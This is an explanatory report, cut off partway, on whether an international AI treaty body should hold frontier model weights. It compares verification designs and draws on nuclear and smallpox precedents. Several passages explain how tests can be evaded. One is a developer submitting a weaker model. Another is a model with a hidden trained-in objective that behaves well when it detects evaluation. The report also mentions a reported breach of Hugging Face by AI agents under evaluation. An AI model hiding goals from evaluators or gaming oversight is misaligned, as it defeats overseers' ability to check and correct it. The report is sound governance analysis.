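# Whether an AI treaty body should ever take custody of model weights

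## What model weights are and what it would mean for a treaty body to hold them

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs, then save the final weights in a file. Anyone with that file, compatible software and enough suitable chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

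Governments and researchers have begun to discuss agreements that would limit how companies and states build the most capable AI models. An international body checking compliance might need to examine models whose developers keep the weights secret, and it could do so by holding a copy of the weights. No such body is known to exist, so the evidence for and against such custody comes mostly from analogy with older inspection regimes, from pilots, and from testing already done within single countries.

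### Why weights are unlike uranium

Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, seal it and compare the stock with the books, so they can detect a shortfall if someone removes any. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so a theft leaves nothing missing. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit network link carries 1.25 billion bytes a second, so the whole file crosses it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A thief who sent the file at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would still finish within a day.

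Returning weights means little for the same reason. A body that gives its copy back cannot show that it kept no other.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, draws the same contrast between data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, and computing hardware, which states can count and restrict because it is physical. Largely for this reason, the Board considers computing power one of the most promising places to check compliance. If an agreement only capped the computing used in training, inspectors could check chips and electricity and might never need to see a model. Weights matter when the agreement concerns the model itself, such as what it can do or whether the model being inspected is the one the developer declared.

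### The vocabulary of checking

A treaty body here means an international organisation or committee that states set up to check compliance with a treaty. Verification researchers call the party that must show it complies the "prover" and the party that checks the "verifier". In this case, the prover is a developer, usually backed by its home government, and the verifier is the treaty body.

The verifier may not be neutral. *AI needs trust*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a country with its own frontier AI companies would be less trusted as a verifier, because it could go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. An international body would presumably employ people from several such countries. The prover therefore has reason to care whether the body can read the weights, however well it protects them from outsiders.

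Several tools let a verifier learn something about a file without reading it. One is a hash, a short fingerprint that is commonly 256 bits long however large the file is. Anyone who runs the same public procedure on the same file gets the same hash. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.

A commitment is a hash that the prover, here the developer, hands over in advance. Suppose a developer gives the treaty body a hash in January and shows inspectors a file in June. The inspectors compute the hash again. A match shows only that the developer has not swapped in a tamer model since January. The January file may never have been the model the company was actually running. The hashes can also differ when the models are nearly the same, since one more step of training gives a new hash even if the model behaves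 almost exactly as before.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can restore it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so someone storing a terabyte of encrypted weights only has to guard a key that would fit on a slip of paper. But a machine ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and from then on it contains a readable copy.

Testers also distinguish between black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, they see only a model's inputs and outputs, as a customer does. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so testers can trace how the model produced an answer, alter the model or retrain it. White-box access does not require custody, because a reviewer could have it for a week on the developer's own machines and take away only notes. Being able to read the weights also does not mean understanding them. The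 UN Scientific Advisory Board judged existing techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying them to another party.

### Four arrangements

The ways a treaty body might examine a secret model differ in where the weights are stored, who can read them, and what leaves the developer's site.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who can read them | What leaves the site |
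|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | In a place the treaty body controls | The developer, unless it has given up its copies; the treaty body, if it has the key | A copy of the weights |
| On-site review | On the developer's premises and machines | The developer, and the reviewers as far as the terms of the visit allow | Agreed findings |
| Remote secure enclave | In a protected part of a computer elsewhere | Only the developer, if the protection holds | An encrypted copy of the weights |
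| Attestation alone | On the developer's machines | Only the developer | Hashes and signed statements |

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that even the operator should not be able to read. Attestation is a signed statement, by hardware or software, about what program or model a machine loaded or ran. Enclaves normally rely on attestation too, because the developer wants proof of what is inside the enclave before sending it a key. But under the fourth arrangement, the verifier receives only the signed statement.

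The enclave is appealing because both sides can keep their secrets. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer and evaluator agree on code that each has reviewed. The developer supplies a private model, the evaluator supplies a private set of tests, and each side learns only the final result. The Board warned that this confidentiality would probably not withstand every state-level attacker. It also found that experts disagreed widely about hardware-based verification between states in general. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought such verification was impossible.

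The table's categories overlap in borderline cases. If the treaty body owns the building that houses the enclave, it has custody of an encrypted copy, whatever the arrangement is called. The Board also mentions neutral data centres, which rival parties would build and guard jointly, so that no single party would control the place where the weights are kept. In such cases it is more useful to ask who could get a readable copy, and with whose help, than to argue over what to call the arrangement.

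### Degrees of custody

"Holding the weights" covers several situations with very different risks. At one extreme, the treaty body has a readable copy. It can run any test without telling the developer which one, retrain the model to find out what it can do, and repeat old tests years later with better methods. But if it loses control of the file, anyone who obtains it has the model.

An encrypted copy without the key is a much weaker form of possession. The developer or its government keeps the key, so the treaty body cannot test the model on its own, and it may not even be sure the file contains the right model until someone decrypts it. The copy serves as preserved evidence. A hash would also expose a later substitution, but only the encrypted copy would preserve the weights if the developer deleted the original. The body could not read that copy, however, if the developer then refused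 to hand over the key.

A treaty body could keep a sealed copy of the weights on the developer's premises, in a container or machine that carries the body's seal, while the company guards the building. The company could force the container open, but if the seal is good, doing so would leave traces. This arrangement barely counts as custody, because the body controls the container but not the site. It may still be the only form of custody worth discussing for a government that will not let weights cross its border.

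In the most limited form of custody, the body might hold one share of a decryption key and no weights. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but two learn nothing about it. If nobody can open the file without the treaty body's share, the body has a veto, and a thief who steals only that share still can't open the file. The veto applies only to copies encrypted with that key, so a developer with an unencrypted copy can ignore it.

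Custody can also be either additional or sole. Under additional custody, the treaty body holds a copy while the developer keeps its own and uses it as before, which adds one more place from which the weights could leak. Under sole custody, the developer gives up its copies and the body holds the only authorised one, which makes sense mainly for a model that a treaty has banned or shelved.

The word "authorised" is necessary because a company that hands over its weights may still have another copy, and examining the file it handed over would not reveal that. A state that ships its last kilogram of plutonium abroad, by contrast, no longer has that kilogram, and inspectors can check reactor records to see whether any plutonium is unaccounted for.

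### Where international agreements stand in December 2026

Nothing Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have announced would let either the United States or China examine the other's AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, traces the two countries' current dialogue on AI to the presidents' May summit in Beijing, and notes that only the Chinese side had announced it as a formal outcome. When Xi visited Washington in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue, set the next round for November and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the purpose was to share methods of testing models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and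 competition* (2026). Two days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had still not settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In Shenzhen, the presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue also met as a separate session. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

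Suitable institutions may be missing as well as political will. The Asia Society briefing argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most testing expertise in the American government, but it works through voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. A treaty body would need testers, and for now most people who can do the work are at the companies it would be checking.

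The United Nations has set up a panel to study AI and a dialogue to discuss its governance, but neither is an inspectorate. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the panel, a group of 40 independent experts that publishes assessments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of a breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to bring governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva for two days in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). New co-chairs are now preparing a second dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observed in September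 that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

Some of the pressure for a verifiable agreement comes from inside the companies. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressing that it asked for preparation and not for a slowdown now. By August the count had passed 1,300, according to the American think tank IFP, which found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. IFP's own proposals include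 a consortium to prototype verification technology, a fully verifiable data centre, use of the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, and guidelines to protect model weights from theft. A treaty body with a copy of the weights would have to support verification and also keep the weights secure, and these aims conflict.

The case for custody therefore depends on which findings, if any, a treaty body could establish only by holding the weights. A finding here is a conclusion the body could report to the member states and defend if one of them disputed it, such as that a model is the one its developer declared, that it lacks some forbidden capability, or that its developer has stopped using it. For many of these, a visit, an enclave or a signed hash may be enough, with less risk to the weights.

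## Theory: what each arrangement could prove

A treaty body that holds a model's weights can learn a great deal about them, but how much it can learn about compliance depends on facts outside the weights, such as which machines run the model and what else the developer has trained. The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) maps those facts in some detail and adapts a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear inspections.

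### Four subgoals and a weakest link

The framework starts with declarations. Companies that own or use large numbers of AI chips report confidentially what they own and what they have trained and run on it. The verifier then has four claims to check:

- **Subgoal 1.A:** the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says it did.
- **Subgoal 1.B:** the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.
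- **Subgoal 2.A:** the known data centres have no large undeclared use.
- **Subgoal 2.B:** there are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, big enough to break the rules.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of AI chips can be in violation. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so the framework is not guaranteed to detect smaller violations.

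Someone who wants to cheat needs only one way to avoid detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a dangerous declared model 90% of the time, misuse of a known data centre 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. A rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the regime would be about 30% reliable, even if the verifier caught dangerous declared models 99% of the time instead of 90%. This estimate ignores cheats who spread small violations over several subgoals.

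Custody mostly improves that 90%. A body with the weights can test a declared model more thoroughly, which is subgoal 1.B, but the copy contains no information about undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. None requires the verifier to keep the weights. Developers would have to declare their weights, but through technology that lets the verifier run tests without reading or removing them.

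### Five findings a treaty body might need

The subgoals describe a whole regime, but a treaty body would more often have to report on one model. The table compares the four arrangements on five findings the body might want.

| Finding | Custody | On-site review | Remote secure enclave | Attestation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the deployed model | Only with a link to the machines serving users | Yes, for the machines and dates inspected | Only with a link to the machines serving users | Yes, if the hardware is sound and every serving machine has it |
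| It scores below a danger threshold | Yes, on any test, as often as the body likes | Yes, on tests the visit allows | Yes, on tests the agreed software can run | Only that a named test ran and gave a certain score |
| It was trained as declared | No, without training records | Partly, from records, staff and repeated training steps | Partly, if the training machines made commitments at the time | Partly, but nobody examines the data itself |
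| It hides no trained-in objective | No proof, but the longest search | No proof, and a shorter search | No proof, and a narrower search | No |
| No other copy or model exists | No | No | No | No |

Custody of the weights proves little about how a model was trained. Finished weights contain no readable record of their training, and quite different training data can produce models that pass the same tests. To check a declared training history, a verifier needs the data, the training code and versions of the model saved along the way. It can then pick part of the run, repeat the declared steps from one saved version and check whether they produce the next.

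Repeating training steps to check a developer's account of how it trained a model works best if the developer committed to each saved version during training. Otherwise, it could invent a history afterwards. The verifier can repeat the steps on any machine both sides trust, and does not need to keep the model. A body that keeps only the finished model cannot run this check. Detecting data and code that a developer has designed to fool the check is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

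A signed attestation can establish that a training run used the file with a particular hash, but the hash does not reveal what the file contains. To find out whether it includes prohibited biological sequences, for example, a person or program has to open it.

### The substitution problem

Suppose a developer serves its customers with a powerful model, S, and gives the treaty body a weaker one, W. If W passes the body's tests, the results are accurate for W but don't show whether S would pass. Neither keeping W for ten years nor holding a cryptographic commitment to it would reveal that customers are using a different model.

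Possession offers a partial remedy. The body can send the same questions to its own copy and to the developer's public service, then compare the answers. But a developer that recognises the inspectors' questions or internet addresses can send those queries to W and everybody else's to S. The same model can also give slightly different answers on different machines, so the body has to tolerate some mismatch and could miss a small substitution. The comparison also doesn't cover models the developer uses privately. Baker and colleagues give disinformation, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of large uses that a check on public products would miss. Reviewers on the developer's premises or software in an enclave could also make the same comparison.

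The body needs a link between the file it examines and the machines doing the work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe how to build one without giving the verifier the weights:

1. Both sides inspect the developer's data centre and a second data centre on neutral ground, and both watch what enters and leaves each building.
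2. While the developer's machines train or run a model, security features in the chips, or trusted network equipment, produce commitments to the data involved, including the model. Both sides can see the commitments.
3. Later, the developer sends the files themselves, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, where software checks them against the commitments.
4. If they match, the software runs the verifier's secret tests on them and releases only the results.
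5. The neutral data centre deletes the files.

If the developer serves customers with S but delivers W for testing, the serving machines will have produced a commitment to S. The hashes will differ, and the check will fail before any test begins. A custodian could use the same commitments to make its copy worth testing, but the assurance would come from the commitments rather than from custody.

The developer can still evade detection by serving some customers from inspected machines running W and doing its important work with S somewhere else. The false model then becomes a problem of undeclared computing (subgoals 2.A and 2.B) rather than of identifying a file, and custody cannot help with that.

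Looser accounts of privacy-preserving tests have the same gap. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes test results that the other side can trust came from the correct code and "the correct data". For a treaty body, most of the difficulty is in establishing that the data are correct. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem with records of a cluster's network traffic that the developer should be unable to alter.

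Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can check only digital files and operations. They also acknowledge that it is not enough on its own for models that use outside tools, such as the internet, as they work, because those tools let data in and out. That leaves a large gap for AI agents. Monitoring the building's traffic is imperfect too, because a developer might smuggle information out in digits that look like noise.

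### Capability has no isotope ratio

"It scores below a danger threshold" is the easiest finding in the table to prove if it describes only a test result. It is harder to prove that the model lacks the dangerous ability. One working cyberattack shows that a model can write one, but a thousand failed attempts may mean either that it can't or that the testers prompted it badly.

Let the testers make *n* attempts with different prompts, tools and extra training, and call their scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Let *C* be the best score anyone could get from the model. Leaving luck aside, no attempt can score above *C*, so

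max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≤ *C*.

More attempts can raise the best observed score, but they cannot establish an upper limit on what the model can do. If the treaty sets the threshold at 60 and the best attempt reaches 41, the body can report the 41 but cannot conclude that 60 is out of reach.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses this to object to the whole idea of an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopic ratios and detect traces of fissile material, and they do not have to be as capable as what they inspect. "AI capabilities have no equivalent," Rost writes, because evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent. A proposal that copies the IAEA without solving this problem would lack what makes the IAEA's findings credible.

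Custody does not remove the objection, because even after holding the weights for twenty years the body would have only a better lower bound on the model's capabilities, not a definite measurement like an isotope ratio. A treaty can, however, define compliance by the score from a specified procedure, which a second team could repeat and a member state could dispute on the facts. A model could still comply and be dangerous, and Baker and colleagues accept that somebody must separately work out whether a technical rule achieves its purpose.

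Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) was more hopeful about the nuclear comparison. It concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no harder than those nuclear arms control had managed. That conclusion relied on AI's dependence on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The argument is a good reply to the claim that AI agreements are impossible to verify, but a weaker one to Rost, whose complaint is about measuring the model.

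Hidden objectives are even harder to rule out. Training may, by accident or design, have given a model a goal that it pursues only in certain circumstances, while behaving well whenever it is being checked. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Access to a model's internals may help auditors find more, though how much more has to be tested by experiment. Even with that access, failing to find a hidden objective would not prove that there is none.

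### Why nobody can show there is no other copy

Nuclear accountancy works because stored material does not multiply. Say a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520. If inspectors measure 512, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is about what the IAEA regards as enough for one bomb. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) describe the agency's core task as detecting in time that a state has diverted significant quantities like this. They distinguish that from arms control between states, where the parties check whether each other's observed behaviour fits what they agreed. Writers on AI often conflate the two. An arms control agreement that capped missiles or warheads would still give inspectors objects to count.

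No such sum exists for weights, because copying them leaves the original untouched. Weights are data, and Harack and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that data has not been copied. This is the biggest problem for sole custody, which is meant to leave the developer without a copy.

A verifier can roughly balance the computing available at a data centre against the work declared there. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. If the verifier can match 95% of them to declared work, 3.6 million are left over, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all month. That is too much slack for an agreement on large-scale training, since Baker and colleagues set out to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months. If the verifier can match 99.9%, the remainder falls to the equivalent of 100 chips running all month.

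A hundred chips would be too few to train a frontier model from scratch, but quite possibly enough to run a stolen or secretly retained one. So accounting for chips can support a claim that nobody is training another large model, but it provides little evidence about whether someone has another copy of an existing one. As a possible exception, Baker and colleagues suggest that monitored chips might keep a model encrypted so that only other monitored chips could decrypt it, which would let a verifier confirm that the model stayed contained. The encryption would have to be in place when the developer first saved the weights, because it would not protect copies made earlier.

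This accounting also assumes the verifier knows where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats hidden data centres as detectable once they have computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. It acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. Secret chip factories would also make the accounts wrong, although Harack and colleagues point out that a country putting money and engineers into its known production has less left for a secret one.

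### The best case for custody

The strongest argument for custody is that a treaty body with readable copies of the weights could retest old models when testing methods improve. Suppose a model passes every test in 2027, and in 2029 researchers invent a far better way of finding hidden objectives. The body could immediately try the new method on every model it had received. It would not have to tell the developers, and they could not stop it. It could not do this if the developers kept the only decryption keys.

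On-site review could support later tests too. The developer would keep a sealed copy and a commitment to it, and the reviewers would return with the new method. An enclave could do the same with an encrypted copy, although the Oxford design deletes the files after each check and so relies on the developer to supply them again. In both cases the commitment would expose a swapped file. Custody would also protect against a developer that deletes the model or refuses to produce it. A treaty could address part of that risk by making deletion or refusal a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume the worst of a state that will not cooperate. But a presumption of guilt would not reveal what the missing model could do, which might be what governments most want to know after a serious accident.

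Testing without notice has limited value, because a developer that has committed to a model cannot alter the weights undetected even if it is warned. The danger is that the developer learns what the tests contain and trains its next model to pass them. This is hard to prevent when the tests run on the developer's premises, where its staff operate the machines. An enclave offers better protection, because the verifier can keep its questions secret while the developer limits what information leaves the enclave.

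Those limits can be very tight. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, and a pass-or-fail result releases one, so a million results would reveal at most one part in 8 million of the file. Long written answers would be riskier, since someone could use them to train an imitation. But a good investigator wants long answers, and the freedom to follow up an odd result with an unplanned test. Baker and colleagues think enclaves might allow this kind of back-and-forth, but warn that human testers make confidentiality harder. Custody therefore keeps a real advantage over an enclave for open-ended investigation, and a smaller one over a long visit with generous terms.

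Developers' power to withdraw access is already a practical worry. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but Rost points out that developers cooperate by choice and can stop at any time. The institute cannot compel disclosure or block a release. A developer can end a site visit by refusing entry, or an enclave test by withholding a key, but it cannot take back a readable copy of the weights that someone else holds.

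Most of the institute's weakness is legal, however, and a treaty requiring developers to give it access to their models would remedy much of it without moving any weights. States can leave treaties: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its departure in 2003. If a state left an AI treaty, a custodian could keep testing the models it already had, but it would receive none of the newer models, which would soon be the important ones.

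### Designs that do without custody

Harack and colleagues do not treat a permanent copy as necessary, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Under those assumptions, they judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where they expect only limited verification even then.

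This judgement is about a design, and no existing system does what it requires. By one estimate, equipment outside the chips might take only months of concentrated work to build and install, whereas new security features inside chips would take years to spread. The neutral data centre still needs a roadmap. It would also hold readable weights inside its machines for as long as a test lasted, so the scheme replaces permanent custody by one party with brief, shared control. This reduces the risk if the protections work, but their failure would create the same kind of risk as permanent custody.

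Interest in checking models without exposing them extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights. That is true of some computations, but it does not establish whether the method is practical for everything a frontier model does.

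On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They start from past cooperation between the two countries and consider how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They present oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. In the ordinary sense of those labels, custody and site visits would be oversight, cryptographic evidence would be proof, and monitored chips or a neutral data centre would be infrastructure.

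Combining these mechanisms would change what a treaty body needed from the weights. Infrastructure could tie a model to the machines that ran it, and proof could establish that an agreed test gave a certain result. Human inspectors would then investigate whatever remained suspicious. They might need a readable model, but only for particular cases and perhaps only for a few weeks. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

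## Case histories: international custody of dangerous materials and weapon designs

Governments have argued since 1946 about whether an international body should hold their most dangerous materials, such as plutonium and smallpox virus, and their most dangerous documents, above all nuclear weapon designs. These designs resemble model weights in that anyone with one copy can make more.

### The Baruch Plan

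On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all dangerous atomic energy activities under one international owner. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an Atomic Development Authority would run every plant that made fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) in dangerous quantities, and would own what the plants produced. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and it would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. Countries could do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence.

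Baruch wanted ownership partly because it would make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors would not have to work out the purpose of a plant run by anyone else, because its existence would be "an unambiguous danger signal". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a State Department study from earlier that year, made a similar argument about uranium mining: an agency that surveyed the deposits itself would be better able to discover illicit operations than any inspection force.

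This reasoning works for large industrial plants, which are hard to hide. It works much less well for model weights, since a hundred chips may be enough to run a copy. A treaty that allowed only the treaty body to hold certain weights would make every other copy illegal, but it would not make those copies easier to find.

Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. An AI treaty body would face the same problem, although its staff could learn by working on models at developers' sites.

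Baruch acknowledged that the Authority's plants would stand on national territory, where a government could seize one. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore insisted on swift punishment and on removing the great powers' veto in such cases. By contrast, a government that seized a treaty body's readable copy of a model could run it as soon as it had loaded the file onto suitable chips.

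The negotiations broke down over who would give up what first. The United States offered to stop making bombs and share its secrets in stages, once a control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first, and critics of the plan called the Authority an international trust that Washington would dominate. The commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The failure is therefore weak evidence against custody in particular, since a plan based on inspection alone might also have failed.

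### Deposits, legal title and a fuel bank

The IAEA, founded in 1957, received a much smaller version of these powers. Article XII of its Statute covers projects that the Agency assists and other arrangements it has agreed to safeguard. Under it, the Agency can require a state to deposit any plutonium or similar material beyond what the state needs for agreed peaceful uses, to prevent stockpiling. If the state asks for the material back, the Agency must return it promptly for use under the same conditions.

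The Agency appears never to have used this power. Between 1978 and 1982, experts it convened tried to design an international store for plutonium, but governments could not agree on the terms, including how freely a state could withdraw its own material. Countries that separated plutonium mostly intended to use it as fuel and did not want to justify each withdrawal to a committee.

The Statute also requires the Agency to protect the material it holds against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and to spread it geographically so that no country or region has a large concentration. Dispersal is sensible for uranium, because if the Agency kept 100 kilograms in five equal stores, a raid on one would yield only 20. The same rule would be harmful for model weights, because every store would contain the whole model. If each of five sites independently had a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given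 year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) separates ownership from possession. Article 86 of its 1957 treaty makes special fissile material Euratom's property, while Article 87 gives whoever has lawfully acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. A power company in Belgium can therefore run a reactor on fuel that legally belongs to Euratom. The arrangement excludes material for defence.

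Legal ownership of nuclear fuel gives Euratom no information about it. Its inspectors get their information from operators' records and site visits, and they could do the same if the operators owned the fuel. A treaty could likewise make a body the legal owner of a model while the developer kept the only copy. Ownership might help the body in court if the developer sold the weights without permission, but the body would have no copy of the model to test.

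The clearest case of an international body owning nuclear material is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, roughly enough for the core of one large power reactor. The Agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived in two shipments in late 2019. The IAEA owns the uranium, the plant stores it, and Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it. A country whose normal supply fails for political reasons can apply to buy some.

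Nobody had to surrender material to create the IAEA's uranium bank. Donors gave about $150 million, and the Agency bought the uranium from commercial suppliers. The uranium is enriched to less than 5%, so a thief would need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it. The bank is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. It does not help the IAEA establish whether any state is complying with its obligations. The nearest AI equivalent would be a treaty body that bought a useful but not especially dangerous model and offered access to countries without one.

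### Smallpox, a material that can be copied

Smallpox virus differs from the nuclear materials in that a laboratory with one live vial can grow more. After the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two national laboratories. Since 1984 the only authorised stocks have been in the United States, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and in Russia, first in Moscow and since 1994 at the Vector institute in Siberia.

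The World Health Organization (WHO) holds no smallpox virus itself. About every two years, it sends experts to inspect safety at the two laboratories that hold the declared stocks, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off a decision to destroy the stocks. WHO can report how the laboratories store and handle them, but it cannot show that no other stocks exist.

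In July 2014, staff clearing a cold room on a government research campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them was still alive. More seriously, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, alleged that the programme had produced smallpox in bulk even though the Soviet Union was one of the two countries authorised to keep the virus. Regular visits to a declared laboratory would not necessarily have revealed the vials or the bulk production.

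If WHO had kept the smallpox virus in Geneva, it still would not have known about the vials in Bethesda. It would also have needed its own guards and high-containment laboratory, and that laboratory would have been one more place from which the virus could escape.

### Libya's weapon designs

In December 2003 Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It handed the IAEA documents on how to design and build a nuclear explosive device, which it had received two years earlier from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. On 23 January 2004 an IAEA spokesman said the Agency had put the drawings under seal and that they were secure, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Libya delivers drawings for nuclear weapons* (2004). The same month, the US State Department said it had removed weapon designs from Libya, the Arms Control Association reported.

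Libya's nuclear weapon design papers went to the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and far better designs, and stayed there under the IAEA's seal. More than four years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) still described them as stored outside Libya under seal. The seal could not stop American officials from opening the container, but it should have revealed any opening.

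The documents helped the Agency work out the likely origin and route of most of the sensitive information. It also drew on interviews with Libyan officials and members of the network, and on information from Pakistan.

Inspectors could not tell from the papers whether Libya had used them. Libya said it had taken no concrete steps towards a weapon. To check this, inspectors visited military research institutes and workshops, interviewed staff and assessed what Libyan industry could make. They concluded that the statement was "not inconsistent" with their findings. The Agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against it. It uses "consistent" for more confident judgements, such as that Libya had told the truth about its later centrifuge purchases.

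The IAEA could not tell whether it had seen everything. Libya also showed inspectors two boxes of microfiche with designs for plants to make fuel and separate plutonium. The boxes were not numbered in sequence, which suggested that others might be missing, and the most sensitive parts of the designs were absent. Libya said there was nothing more. The IAEA recorded that answer and said it would keep looking.

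Sealing Libya's papers kept them from Libya and from anyone who might have stolen them there, but it did not stop other copies of weapon information from circulating. The Agency found that members of the smuggling network had a substantial amount of this information, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. It also found that much of the network's sensitive material was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread.

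### The Tinner papers

Some of those files were in Switzerland. Swiss prosecutors had been investigating three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, for supplying Khan's network, and had seized many of their papers. In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the evidence included nuclear weapon designs.

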